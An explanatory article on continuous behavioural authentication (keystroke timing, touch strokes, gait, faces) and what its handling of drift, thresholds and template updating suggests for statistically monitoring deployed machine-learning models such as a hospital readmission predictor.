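# Adapting a classifier to changing behaviour: what continuous authentication suggests for monitoring deployed AI systems

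## What continuous authentication and model monitoring have in common

Continuous authentication repeatedly and unobtrusively checks, during a session, that the user is still the authorised person. A password or fingerprint establishes identity only at login, so it offers no protection if the owner then walks away from an unlocked laptop. Continuous authentication covers the rest of the session with evidence the user produces anyway, such as typing rhythm, touchscreen strokes or the movement of a phone while its owner walks. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's rules for online identity, call this "session monitoring" and list typing cadence, location and browser settings among the usable signals. When the signals suggest fraud, the guidelines recommend making the user authenticate again, ending the session or notifying support staff.

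Operators of machine-learning models have a similar problem, because a model that passes its tests before release then receives inputs that nobody tested. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) treat any measurement of a system as monitoring once the system is at least partly in operation. Their most basic category covers whether the system continues to work as intended. An authentication system similarly checks whether a person's behaviour still matches what it recorded at the start.

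### One typing session

Suppose a computer records when a logged-in user presses and releases each key as she begins an email. She presses T at 0 milliseconds and releases it at 95, then presses H at 140 and releases it at 230. The hold time, from pressing a key to releasing it, is 95 ms for T and 90 ms for H. Flight time is measured from the press or release of one key to the press or release of the next, and *Transfer Learning of Keystroke Dynamics for Cross-Device User Authentication* (2026) lists four versions: first release to second press (here 45 ms), release to release (135), press to press (140) and first press to second release (230). Two keystrokes therefore yield six numbers, the same six that *A Review of Several Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2025) counts.

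Software condenses these raw timings into features. *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (Dibya, Minar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for free text that turns each typed word into 85 statistics, including averages, measures of rhythm and the overlap between keys.

During enrolment, the system collects samples from the owner and stores a template, a description of her behaviour with which it will compare new samples. Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026) test several matchers in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*. The simplest takes the difference between the new sample and the template's average for each feature, divides it by the amount that feature normally varies, and adds up the results. A deviation of 20 ms therefore counts much more against a very regular typist than against an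 erratic one. A smaller total means a better match, and reversing its sign gives a score that is higher for better matches. Dibya and colleagues instead use four neural networks and combine their similarity scores into a weighted sum.

Finally, the system compares the score with a threshold. While the score stays above it, the session continues and the user notices nothing. If the score falls below it, the system requires explicit re-authentication, in which the user proves her identity by other means, usually a password. In the design by Dibya and colleagues, she returns to the login stage, where a separate model also checks how she types the password.

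### Errors, and why a continuous check can afford them

No threshold separates the owner from impostors perfectly. Suppose ten samples from the owner score 92, 88, 85, 81, 78, 74, 71, 66, 62 and 54, and ten from impostors score 68, 59, 51, 47, 43, 38, 33, 29, 22 and 15. With the threshold at 60, one owner sample fails and one impostor sample passes. The false rejection rate (the share of genuine samples rejected) is 10%, and so is the false acceptance rate (the share of impostor samples accepted). Lowering the threshold to 50 lets every owner sample pass but raises the false acceptance rate to 30%. Raising it to 75 rejects every impostor sample, but also half of the owner's. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where these two rates are equal, here 10%.

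That is close to a real result from Dibya and colleagues, who report an EER of 10.05% for free typing by 75 users, against 3.77% for their password stage. When they limited false acceptances to 5%, the free-text stage accepted 83.53% of genuine samples, so it rejected about one in six. The EER is a convenient summary, but it can mislead. Of the four matchers that Parkinson and colleagues compared, the one with the lowest EER rejected 86.4% of genuine samples when they capped false acceptances at 1%, while one with a higher EER rejected 79.7%.

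Such rates would be unacceptable at a login that relied on the biometric alone. Biometric Update, in *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, reported that NIST had tightened its permitted false match rate for biometrics from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. However, Kumar, Kundu and Phoha (2018), in *Continuous Authentication Using One-class Classifiers and their Fusion*, argue that a continuous check need not be as accurate as a login, because it decides at frequent intervals and can wait for several rejections in a row before locking the user out.

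Waiting for several consecutive rejections before requesting a password can make false requests much rarer while still catching an impostor quickly. Suppose the system judges one window of typing every ten seconds, wrongly rejecting the owner 10% of the time and wrongly accepting an impostor 10% of the time. If a single rejection triggers a password request, the owner faces a needless one every 100 seconds on average. If the system instead requires *t* consecutive rejections, and each window is rejected independently with probability *p*, the average wait until a request is (1 − *p*^*t*) / ((1 − *p*)*p*^*t*) windows. For *t* = 3, the owner (*p* = 0.1) types for an average of about 1,110 windows, or three hours, between false requests. An impostor (*p* = 0.9) types for an average of 3.7 windows, or about 37 seconds, before a request.

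*Touchalytics* (Frank, Biedert and colleagues, 2012) measured a related gain on touchscreens, using recordings of 41 people reading and comparing images on phones. It described a system that asks for the password again after a run of negative results. A single stroke of the finger gave an equal error rate (EER) of about 13%, and averaging the classifier's scores over 11 or 12 strokes reduced it to 2–3%. However, waiting for that many strokes delays the first decision. People made one stroke every 1.0 to 3.9 seconds depending on the task, so the first decision took between 11 and 43 seconds, and an intruder who finished sooner would not be detected. Later decisions come faster because they use a sliding window of recent strokes.

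The independence assumption holds fairly well for random slips but fails when something lasting has changed. An owner with a bandaged finger may fail nearly every window, instead of one in ten at random, and waiting for three rejections in a row then protects her very little. Repetition averages out noise but does not help with drift, which is change over time in the data a classifier receives or in what those data mean.

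### The loop around a deployed model

A hospital can monitor a model in much the same way as the typist. Suppose the model uses patient records to predict which patients will return within 30 days of discharge. A monitor compares recent records with those from before the model's release, and alerts the staff if they differ by more than a set amount. A month later the hospital learns which patients did return, and can use these true outcomes, called labels, to calculate the error rate directly. If the error rate has risen too far, engineers investigate and perhaps retrain the model on newer data. The retrained model then needs a new baseline, and monitoring starts again.

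*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes turning this loop into a sequence of statistical tests. The first checks whether the data before and after deployment come from the same distribution. If they do not, a second checks whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance τ that the user sets in advance. If accuracy was 90% at release and τ is 3 percentage points, the second test raises an alarm only if there is good evidence that accuracy is now below 87%. After an alarm, the operator looks for the affected patient groups, collects labels for them and recalibrates the model. Practice lags well behind this proposal. The paper cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had any plan for surveillance after deployment.

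Their scheme depends on labels, which they describe as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The experts Rao and colleagues consulted had the same complaint, and said they also lacked agreed baselines and limits for acceptable deviation. A language model's output often has no reference answer to compare it with.

| | Continuous authentication | Monitoring a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
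| Under watch | The person at the device | The model and the data it receives |
| Reference | Template | Baseline error rate or stored distribution |
| Comparison | Similarity score | Difference in the data, or loss of accuracy |
| Alarm | Score below threshold, often several times running | Difference beyond a set limit |
| Response | Password request | Investigation, new labels, retraining |
| Arrival of the truth | Seconds after an alarm; otherwise rarely | Days or months later, or never |

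The last row matters more than it may seem. When the system rejects a sample, it requests a password, which provides a rough label within seconds because someone who enters the right password is probably the owner. Accepted samples get no such check, so a false acceptance can go unnoticed indefinitely, and many systems later learn from accepted samples.

### Kinds of drift

In covariate shift, some inputs *x* become more or less common, but the relation between *x* and the correct answer *y* stays the same. For example, a hospital might begin to treat older patients, while a patient with given readings runs the same risk as before. A typist might switch from emails to spreadsheets and use different keys, while any given rhythm is as good a sign of her identity as before.

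In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. For example, when new clinical guidelines change how doctors treat a condition, patients with the same readings as before have different outcomes. *Assentication* (2017) gives an example from typing, where people sometimes switch from two hands to one within a session. After the switch, a slow, halting rhythm that used to indicate a stranger comes from the owner.

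This distinction determines what a monitor can detect without labels. Dolin and colleagues define concept drift strictly, with the distribution of inputs unchanged, so a test that examines only inputs must miss it. Real changes are usually mixed, as one-handed typing is, and leave some trace in the inputs, but a monitor cannot tell from that trace alone whether the right answers have changed too.

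Dolin and colleagues also describe label shift, in which the mix of correct answers changes while each kind of case looks the same as before. Their example is the seasonal rise and fall of flu. By that definition, a hijacked session is also a label shift, because the samples switch from "owner" to "impostor" though neither person types any differently. So the event that continuous authentication is meant to catch is itself a change in the data, and it appears in the same input as the harmless changes.

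### Three places where the change can lie

When scores fall, the cause may lie in the surroundings, in the monitored subject or in the monitor. The eight-week experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, in which 85 people typed the same 40 passwords every week, includes all three causes.

The surroundings changed in week five, when a Covid lockdown moved participants from university computers to their own. With other factors held constant, the switch raised the probability of a wrong decision by about half a percentage point. Recorded typing can also change without a new keyboard. *Impact of Network and Host Characteristics on the Keystroke Pattern* (2020) concerns remote desktop sessions, where the condition of the network and the computers affects the keystroke timings received. The hospital model's surroundings include its patients and its measuring equipment.

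The subject also changed. Each week between enrolment and test added about 1.7 percentage points to the probability of error. People get more practised or more tired and, most importantly, someone else sometimes starts using the keyboard. For an AI model, the corresponding event is a new version from the supplier or further training during use.

The monitor is the easiest of the three to forget. Parkinson and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network three times on identical data, changing only the random seed that sets its starting point. The standard deviation of its EER was 1.8 percentage points across seeds, compared with 3.1 across different groups of typists. For a Transformer, a newer type of network, the figures were 0.6 and 3.3. So retraining a matcher can change its error rate even when nobody's typing has changed. Moving the threshold or replacing the baseline has a similar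 effect in either field.

The classifier has a different role in each field, which complicates the comparison. In continuous authentication, it monitors a person. In the hospital, the classifier is itself monitored, and the monitor may be just a statistical test with a stored baseline. "Adaptation" can therefore mean that the monitored model is learning, that the baseline is changing, or both.

Parkinson and colleagues could separate these causes because they knew the date of every session, the week in which the computers changed and the seed of every training run. A system in use typically has a score, a threshold and a reference that the monitor compares new data with, such as a template, a baseline error rate or a stored distribution. With a frozen reference, lasting drift in a legitimate user's behaviour keeps producing alarms. A moving reference follows the drift and avoids these alarms,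 but it risks masking, in which adaptation absorbs a real change and no alarm sounds.

In *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns*, Mattukat and Lichter (2026) ask how an authentication system whose profiles adapt can tell legitimate gradual change from a gradual, deliberate attempt to deceive it. A participant in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues asked a related question about AI systems, which was what happens to drift monitoring when the loop between monitoring and intervention gets tighter. Both are versions of a more general question: when a monitor learns from what it watches, which changes in the surroundings, the subject and the monitor itself can it still report?

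## How much behaviour changes and what a fixed classifier loses

The number of false rejections a frozen reference causes depends on how fast people's behaviour changes. Published measurements vary widely, partly because some traits are steadier than others and partly because many researchers test in ways that hide drift.

### Losses by trait

In *ContAuth*, which proposes a scheme for updating classifiers, Chauhan, Kwon and colleagues (2020) cite earlier findings that touch-based systems lost 5% of their accuracy after a week and that a system for unlocking phones by eye movements lost 15%. They also trained networks on the early sessions of several datasets and tested them, unchanged, on later sessions. The networks did worst on muscle signals, which skin sensors had recorded from ten people making seven hand movements over five days. After a single session, the network accepted fewer than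 40% of genuine samples.

| Trait | People | Time span | Loss with an unchanged classifier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touchscreen strokes | 41 | One week | Accuracy down 5% | Chauhan and colleagues, citing earlier work |
| Vocal resonance | 29 | Two weeks | Accuracy down 5% | Chauhan and colleagues, citing earlier work |
| Deep breathing | 10 | Four weeks | Genuine acceptances down 15–20% | Chauhan and colleagues |
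| Walking | 14 | Three sessions | Genuine acceptances down by about half | Chauhan and colleagues |
| Muscle signals | 10 | Five days | Genuine acceptances below 40% | Chauhan and colleagues |
| Typed passwords | 85 | Seven weeks | EER up 10 to 12 percentage points | Parkinson and colleagues |

The first five rows describe classifiers from 2012 to 2020, most of them tested on very few people. Their results also mix changes in the person with changes in the recording conditions. The walkers wore different shoes and clothes, and the researchers recorded them on six models of phone. Muscle sensors may sit slightly differently each time someone puts them on.

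Even the touch figure is uncertain. *Gesture-based Continuous Authentication for Wearable Devices* (Chauhan, Asghar and colleagues, 2016) gives the same touch study's median EER as 0% within a session and 2–3% across sessions, a smaller loss. Frank and colleagues, who ran the study, warned that they had measured behaviour over a fairly short time, and that studying long-term change would mean giving people devices for much longer.

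The password experiment by Parkinson and colleagues best isolates the effect of ageing. They built each template from sessions up to a given week, compared it with samples from the same week or a later one, and grouped the results by the gap in weeks. The EER of their most accurate matcher, the Transformer, rose from 14.6% with no gap to 25.5% with a seven-week gap, and that of the simplest matcher rose from 21.0% to 33.1%. All four matchers did worse at seven weeks than at zero in each of the five groups of test participants.

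The matchers aged at similar rates. Their starting error rates spanned 12.6 percentage points, but the increases over seven weeks differed by only 2.3 points, and the matchers' ranking never changed. The paper therefore advises choosing a matcher by its accuracy within a session and scheduling re-enrolment to deal with ageing. That seems sound for these four, though there was some evidence, depending on the statistical model, that the Transformer ages faster than the simplest matcher.

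Practice probably explains part of the drift. Haasnoot, Barnhoorn and colleagues, in *Towards understanding the effects of practice on behavioural biometric recognition performance*, note that psychologists attribute much of the long-run variation in a person's behaviour to growing skill. Each participant in the password experiment typed each password four times a week, so a template from week one records someone still learning to type it. If practice is part of the cause, drift should slow as the skill settles. Extending the first two months' loss in a straight line to a year would then overstate it, and Parkinson and colleagues make no claim about years of use.

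### How typing can change while the error rate does not

A result from Dibya and colleagues seems to contradict all this. They analysed recordings of 133 people who typed the same 16-character password over 110 days in 2009, in an average of about 57 sessions each. Typing latency changed by a statistically significant amount for 66.7% of them, yet the EER of a simple baseline stayed within half a percentage point of 18.5% for 90 days. The baseline adds up scaled differences, like the simplest matcher above.

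One reason both findings can be true is that a statistically significant change can be small. Suppose a typist's average flight time falls from 140 to 130 ms, and her sessions have a standard deviation of 15 ms. In a comparison of 28 early sessions with 28 late ones, the standard error of the difference is 15 × √(2/28), or about 4 ms. The 10 ms change is 2.5 times that, which is enough for significance. But it is only two-thirds of a standard deviation, while a stranger who averages 200 ms is still four standard deviations from her template, so the matcher can easily tell them apart.

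The EER also doesn't reflect drift that shifts all scores equally, because whoever calculates it picks the threshold after seeing the scores. In the earlier example of twenty scores, a threshold of 60 rejected one of the owner's ten samples and accepted one of the ten impostor samples. If a new keyboard lowers every score by 10 points, a threshold of 50 gives the same 10% error rates, so the EER is unchanged. But a deployed system with its threshold still at 60 now rejects three of the owner's ten samples. If only the owner's scores fall by 10 points, they overlap more with the impostors' scores and the EER rises to 20%.

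*Client-Side Continuous Authentication Using Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) measured this effect in 99 people who typed a password in two sessions. The researchers trained a model for each person and chose the thresholds using the first session, then applied both unchanged to the second. Their main model was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the timings into a probability. In the second session, it still ranked a random genuine sample above a random impostor sample about 90% of the time, but at the old thresholds its false acceptance and false rejection rates averaged about 19%. A designer choosing among the five models tested by ranking alone would have picked the random forest, which combines many decision trees. It ranked the samples best but had the highest average error at the old thresholds, 18 points above that of logistic regression.

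An average over users can hide a further loss. *Keystroke Biometrics*, a study of 111 participants, found that everyday conditions such as background music, exercise and playing games raised the false rejection rate by 3.6 percentage points for one classifier and 5.0 for another. The study also simulated locking accounts after three failed attempts, with these conditions affecting users half the time, and 30% of users were locked out before their 50th session. These disturbances pass within hours, so a template updated to fit them would soon be wrong again.

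None of this fully reconciles the two password studies. Parkinson and colleagues found that the matcher's EER rose by 12 points in seven weeks, while Dibya and colleagues found no rise in 90 days with the same kind of matcher, even though both used a measure that allows for a shifted threshold. The difference may be due to practice. Dibya and colleagues had people type a single password over and over, so the typists' skill may have settled early, whereas Parkinson and colleagues used 40 passwords with little practice on each. The Parkinson measurement deserves more weight as evidence about ageing, because the study varied the time gap deliberately and reported the uncertainty at each step. The flat baseline is better evidence that typing can remain recognisable for three months than that it usually does.

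There is also reason for caution about the more accurate model that Dibya and colleagues built on the same recordings, because its most important input feature was the day of the week. If participants tended to come in on regular days, the day alone would help to identify them, and the model would look robust to drift in typing partly because it was relying on their schedules. Dibya and colleagues instead take the feature's importance to mean that people type differently on a Monday and a Friday.

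### How test design hides drift

A deployed classifier always classifies samples recorded after those it was trained on. Many experiments don't keep this order, and the effect on accuracy can be large. Dibya and colleagues compared the two approaches on KeyRecs, a public dataset with two typing sessions per person. Accuracy was 95.03% when the training data included samples from both sessions. It was 86.41% when they trained on the first session and tested on the second, so the error rate rose from 5% to almost 14%. The classifier trained on both sessions had already learned how each person typed in the second session when it was tested on it.

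Two sessions are not enough to tell whether the change was temporary or lasting. A typist who was tired on the second day may return to her old rhythm on the third, but one who has learned a faster way of typing will not. Both changes produce the same drop in accuracy, but only the lasting one is a good reason to replace the template.

*FETA* (Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues, 2022) tested the same problem on touchscreens with far more data, from 470 people who used their own phones for up to 31 daily sessions and another 45 in a laboratory. Picking the training strokes at random from a person's whole record, instead of using the earliest ones, made the EER look 3.8 percentage points lower. Other shortcuts also made the results look better, such as training the classifier on the same people who later play the attackers. In a common test setting, the shortcuts together made the EER look 8.9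 points lower.

Of the 30 touch studies that Georgiev and colleagues reviewed, 18% chose their training data at random and another 30% did not clearly explain how they chose it. The median study had 40 participants and two sessions. Typing research was also slow to account for time. *A Practical Evaluation of Free-Text Keystroke Dynamics* claimed to be the first study to respect the order of the data, and Ayotte, Banavar and colleagues, in *Study of Intra- and Inter-user Variance in Password Keystroke Dynamics*, called the effects of time "largely unstudied". Older accuracy figures from shuffled data are therefore a poor guide to how a frozen template would perform after a month.

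In *Adaptability of current keystroke and mouse behavioral biometric systems*, a survey of 81 articles that appeared online in October 2025, Subash, Song and colleagues describe a longer record, in which 103 people typed as they normally would over two and a half years. Other datasets they list cover much less time, such as one with three sessions over 28 days. Parkinson and colleagues cite several methods for updating keystroke templates, so the survey's conclusion that current keystroke and mouse systems cannot adapt to changing behaviour is too strong as a statement about research. Parkinson and colleagues also note that tests of such methods never measure the full drift, because every reported error rate already includes the benefit of updating.

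The developers of the hospital's readmission model could make the same mistake. If they test it on patients drawn at random from the years they trained it on, they learn how well it would have worked in those years, but not how well it will work in the following year.

### The case for leaving the classifier alone

Some behaviour changes slowly enough that constant updating may not be worth the risk. In *Data Driven Authentication*, Kayacık, Just and colleagues (2014) studied which apps people open on their phones, which wireless networks and phone masts are nearby, and at what times. From these the phone computes a "comfort" score, which is high when current use fits the owner's profile. They applied this to datasets of 7, 25 and 100 users, some of whom took part for about a year. Drift was so gradual that it might not be noticeable for several months. They concluded that a fixed profile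 with periodic retraining was enough, and that more frequent updates might mean asking users for confirmation more often.

The conclusion looks a little generous given their own graphs. One user's score fell from above 0.7 to 0.5 in six months, which may be harmless. Another's fell from 0.5 to below zero in a year. One phone in their attack experiments had an alarm threshold of 0.2, so a phone whose profile aged like the second user's would eventually challenge its owner all the time. People's routines can also change suddenly. When one participant moved to another city, the score dropped at once and stayed low until the researchers retrained the profile. Updating the old profile worked about as well as training a new one.

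This is an argument for adapting rarely and at chosen moments, and it applies best to habits. Georgiev and colleagues mention some similar evidence for finger movements, from a study that followed 40 people's touch behaviour for six months with promising results. The argument does not carry over to the password typists, whose error rates rose substantially within seven weeks.

The case for a frozen template is strongest for physical traits. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of fingerprints from more than 15,000 people over up to twelve years, which found minimal deterioration when image quality was controlled. Faces visibly age, but ageing may hardly affect a good enough description of a face. *Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems Still Necessary?* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2020) tests this on 46 people who had photographed themselves daily for periods from under a year to twelve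 years. Each person's template began as their first five photographs.

The frozen template had an average EER of 16.5% with an older, hand-designed way of describing faces, and 2.54% with FaceNet, a neural network trained to place photographs of the same person close together. FaceNet's average was slightly better than its 3.51% on the earliest test photographs, so there was no sign that the template became less accurate over time. Better features reduced errors more than updating did, since the best updating method only lowered the hand-designed description's EER to 7.12%. But using a neural network was not always enough, because a second version of FaceNet, trained on different photographs, had an EER of 15.78% without updating.

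Orrù and colleagues found that updating the owner's template still helped when the system chose carefully which new photographs to keep. The better FaceNet's EER fell from 2.54% to 0.62%. When the system added every photograph it had accepted, the EER rose to 2.70%, slightly worse than with no updating. They think this was probably because the system had accepted some photographs of other people and added them to the template.

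## How the classifier is updated

When a system learns from a new sample, its designer has to choose how far that sample moves the reference and how long older samples continue to affect it. The available rules differ mainly in how quickly older samples lose their effect. We assume for now that every sample the system learns from comes from the owner.

### Growing and sliding windows

The simplest rules keep a gallery of samples and recompute the template after each addition. *Continual Retraining of Keystroke Dynamics Based Authenticator* (Kang, Hwang and Cho, 2007) tested two of these rules on the login typing of 21 users. A growing window keeps the enrolment samples and adds every new one. A moving window, now often called a sliding window, holds a fixed number of the most recent samples, so each new sample replaces the oldest. Both worked better than a classifier that was not updated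 after enrolment.

Suppose a typist held keys down for 100 ms on average in each of ten enrolment sessions, and her next session averages 110 ms. A growing window now covers all eleven sessions, and its mean rises to 100.9 ms. A sliding window of ten sessions drops the oldest one, and its mean rises to 101 ms. The two windows give similar results at first, but after 50 new sessions, enrolment sessions still make up a sixth of the growing window, while the sliding window has contained none since the tenth new session.

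A growing window can also make the template too tolerant. If the typist's hold time stays at 110 ms, a gallery with equal numbers of old and new samples has a mean of 105 ms, which fits neither period. If the standard deviation is 5 ms within each period, it rises to about 7 ms across the whole gallery.

Many matchers allow for spread. The one used in *A New Protocol to Evaluate the Resistance of Template Update Systems* (Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi, 2013) counts a timing as a match if it falls within a band around the gallery's mean and median. The band widens with the standard deviation. It would run from 90 to 110 ms for the original gallery and from about 93 to 117 ms for the mixed one. With the wider band, more of the owner's samples match, but so do more of other people's.

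In *A study on user-specific threshold configuration for keystroke dynamics*, Pisani compared the rules on two sets of typed passwords. Each system enrolled a user with 50 samples and then received a stream in which 30% of the samples came from other people. It learned from every sample it accepted.

| Update rule | False acceptances (51 users) | False rejections (51 users) | False acceptances (99 users) | False rejections (99 users) |
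|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 21.4% | 61.3% | 4.5% |
| Growing window | 31.2% | 4.0% | 73.3% | 1.6% |
| Sliding window | 14.0% | 9.7% | 54.7% | 3.6% |
| Sliding window, threshold also updated | 11.0% | 11.2% | 41.5% | 6.0% |

The growing window nearly eliminated false rejections but accepted more impostors, while the sliding window reduced both kinds of error. Wider spread is probably only part of the reason the growing window accepted more impostors. It also keeps every impostor sample accepted by mistake, and with false acceptance rates this high, it must have collected many of them.

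In the last row, the system recalculated each user's threshold whenever the gallery changed. It set the threshold at the lowest score any gallery sample got against the template, after discarding outliers. This lowered false acceptances in both datasets. One user's threshold fell, and the system rejected fewer of that user's genuine samples, but another user's threshold rose, and the system rejected many of that user's genuine samples towards the end of the stream.

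Designers can also combine the two windows. Giot and colleagues kept one gallery of each kind for every user and averaged the two scores. Averaging gave a much lower EER than no updating when they admitted samples fairly freely and impostors supplied 30% to 50% of the stream.

When a gallery is full, the sample removed to make room for a new one need not be the oldest. Donida Labati, Piuri and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive ECG Biometric Recognition*, worked with heart signals, which change within hours as people move and rest. One of their rules replaces the stored template that most resembles the new one. This preserves variety, so the gallery can hold both a resting heartbeat and one from exercise. Another replaces the template that least resembles the new one, which removes noisy recordings but may also discard a template of a normal state that will return later in the day.

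Comparisons between rules also depend on how researchers summarise the errors. *Performance Evaluation of Biometric Template Update* (Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi, 2012) summarises one set of scores, from a system that updated itself over eight typing sessions, in three ways. A separate EER for each session showed accuracy falling fast. Averaging each session with all the earlier ones made the fall look mild, and a single EER for the whole period hid it. Pisani's figures are likewise totals for the whole stream, so they show which rule made fewer errors overall but not whether its advantage was growing or shrinking by the end.

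### The exponential average

An exponential average needs no gallery. It stores one number for each feature and moves that number a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation:

*m*ₜ = (1 − *a*)*m*ₜ₋₁ + *a x*ₜ

Here *m*ₜ₋₁ is the old reference, *x*ₜ is the new observation and *a* is a step size between 0 and 1. If *a* is 0.1 per session, then for the typist whose mean hold time is 100 ms, a session at 110 ms moves the reference to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 110 = 101 ms. A second session at 110 ms moves it to 101.9 ms. NIST's *Forecasting with Single Exponential Smoothing* gives the same rule as the old value plus *a* times the last error. The first error was 10 ms, so the reference moved by 1 ms.

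Applying the formula repeatedly shows how quickly the rule forgets. *Multi-armed Bandits*, a textbook chapter on learning from rewards, works this out for estimates of how good an action is, and the algebra is the same for hold times. After *n* updates,

*m*ₙ = (1 − *a*)ⁿ*m*₀ + *a x*ₙ + *a*(1 − *a*)*x*ₙ₋₁ + *a*(1 − *a*)²*x*ₙ₋₂ + … + *a*(1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻¹*x*₁

The weights add up to 1. With *a* = 0.1, the latest session counts for 10%, the one before it for 9% and the one before that for 8.1%. Enrolment keeps a weight of 0.9ⁿ, which never reaches zero but soon becomes negligible.

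| Rule | What it stores | Enrolment's weight after 1 new session | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing window, ten enrolment sessions | All samples | 91% | 50% | 17% |
| Sliding window of ten sessions | The latest ten sessions | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Exponential average, *a* = 0.1 | One number per feature | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |

After 50 updates, 99.5% of the exponential reference is data the system collected after enrolment. Enrolment is often the only time anyone firmly establishes who is typing.

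The plain average of a growing window also fits this formula, with a step that shrinks as samples accumulate. It suits a quantity that doesn't change, because the average converges to the true value. An average with a constant step never converges, which according to the chapter is an advantage when the true value keeps changing.

A larger step *a* makes the reference follow real change faster, but it also makes the reference more sensitive to random variation. Suppose the typist's behaviour is stable but her session averages vary randomly with a standard deviation of 15 ms. In the long run, the reference then varies with a standard deviation of 15 × √(*a*/(2 − *a*)), which is 3.4 ms for *a* = 0.1 and 8.7 ms for *a* = 0.5.

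How quickly the classifier adapts depends on the interval between updates as well as the step size. At one update per session, the 50 updates needed to reduce the weight of the enrolment data to 0.5% might take a typist several weeks. If the system instead updated after every ten-second window of typing, they would take just over eight minutes.

### Learning from one sample at a time

An exponential average updates a description of the owner, but many systems instead train a classifier to separate the owner from other people. They can update the classifier with a gradient step, which changes its weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the error on the latest sample. Updating the exponential average is also a gradient step, because if the error is ½(*x* − *m*)² for a sample *x* and average *m*, a step of size *a* changes *m* by *a*(*x* − *m*).

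A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the features, *w*·*x*. The owner's samples are labelled *y* = +1 and everyone else's *y* = −1. A common measure of error, the hinge loss, is max(0, 1 − *y*(*w*·*x*)). If the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1, the loss is zero and the sample leaves the weights unchanged. Otherwise the rule adds *ηyx* to the weights, where *η* is the step size.

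Suppose a keystroke sample scores 0.4, its squared feature values add up to 2 and *η* is 0.1. The step raises the score to 0.6 if the sample is labelled "owner" and lowers it to 0.2 if it is labelled "impostor". The direction of the update therefore depends on the label, and a live session rarely supplies a reliable one.

### ContAuth's two speeds

The ContAuth system of Chauhan and colleagues updates its two parts at different rates. A recurrent neural network, which processes a signal step by step, turns a short stretch of breathing sound, movement or muscle activity into 64 to 256 features. A linear classifier then uses these features to classify the signal as coming from one of the registered users or from an outsider. The classifier is updated with a gradient step after every sample, which takes about 5 milliseconds on a small computer board. The system also stores the samples and, after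 each session, trains the recurrent network on them for a few more rounds, which takes between 25 seconds and five minutes on the board's graphics processor.

The slower step is necessary because the linear classifier can only reweight the features it receives. If two people's breathing comes to look the same in those features, no set of weights will separate them.

The tests used the small walking, muscle and four-week breathing datasets already described, and a shorter breathing study of ten people in three sessions a few days apart. ContAuth accepted more than 85% of genuine samples in every session for breathing and walking, and at least 70% for muscle signals. The unchanged network's acceptance rate fell as low as about 45% on the breathing and walking data.

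Retraining the network between sessions, without the fast classifier, improved results only marginally on most datasets, so the sample-by-sample updates seem to account for most of the gain. False acceptances fell from 28% with the unchanged network to 11% for walking, and from 7% to 0.85% for sniffing, so the gain did not come simply from accepting everyone. Chauhan and colleagues concede that a false acceptance rate of about 10% may be too high for financial transactions.

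The paper does not say where the labels for these updates come from. When someone registers, the system assigns an identity, which serves as the label. Samples of outsiders come from public datasets, so their labels are known too. But for samples that arrive during use, the paper says only that the classifier "updates itself" as it makes its decision.

If the experiment updated the classifier using people's true identities, its results describe a system that someone corrects after every sample. That would be impractical on a real device, which would have to ask for a password after every breath. If the experiment used the classifier's own decisions, the results are more impressive, but one mistake could make the next more likely. The 85% figure shows that a classifier can follow changing behaviour when its updates are good enough. Without knowing where the labels came from, it is hard to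 tell whether an unsupervised device would do as well.

Another limitation of the attack tests is that no dataset had attacks in its last session, because the researchers wanted to imitate a quiet period. For walking and the shorter breathing study, all the attacks came in the first test session. The four-week study had two attackers in each of its first two test sessions, and the muscle study had one in each of its first three. The false acceptance rates therefore don't cover the classifier after its longest period of adaptation, when an accumulated error would be most likely to show.

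### Forgetting

Training a neural network on new data can abruptly erase what it learned earlier, because old and new knowledge are stored in the same weights. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Chauhan and colleagues observed it when they enrolled half the users and then added the rest one at a time. With no protection against forgetting, the network ended up accepting every attack in every dataset, presumably because it had lost what it had learned about outsiders.

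One remedy is elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The network minimises

*L*(*θ*) = *L*_new(*θ*) + (*λ*/2) Σₖ *F*ₖ(*θ*ₖ − *θ*\*ₖ)²

The first term is the error on the new data. The second is a penalty for changing the weights, where *θ*ₖ is a weight's new value, *θ*\*ₖ is its value after the earlier training, and *F*ₖ estimates how strongly the old predictions depend on that weight. The constant *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. With *λ* = 1, changing a weight by 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.5 if *F* is 4, but only 0.0125 if *F* is 0.1. The penalty therefore keeps the important weights close to their old values and lets the others change more freely.

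This remedy was not enough in ContAuth, where Chauhan and colleagues used it only for adding users. The system then accepted only about 60% of genuine breathing samples. They got better results from iCaRL, which stores some of the old training samples, mixes them with the new user's, and trains the network to reproduce its earlier scores for the old users. The best versions stored between 5% and 40% of the training data.

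Forgetting here is the network's best previous score on an earlier task minus its current score on that task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, average forgetting with iCaRL was at most 0.02. It was hardly higher with a cruder method that retrained only the network's last layer. But after the last new user joined, the cruder method scored between 0.26 and 0.61 on the breathing datasets, compared with 0.89 to 0.94 for iCaRL. A low forgetting score therefore proves little by itself, because a classifier that never learns anything would also have a forgetting score of zero.

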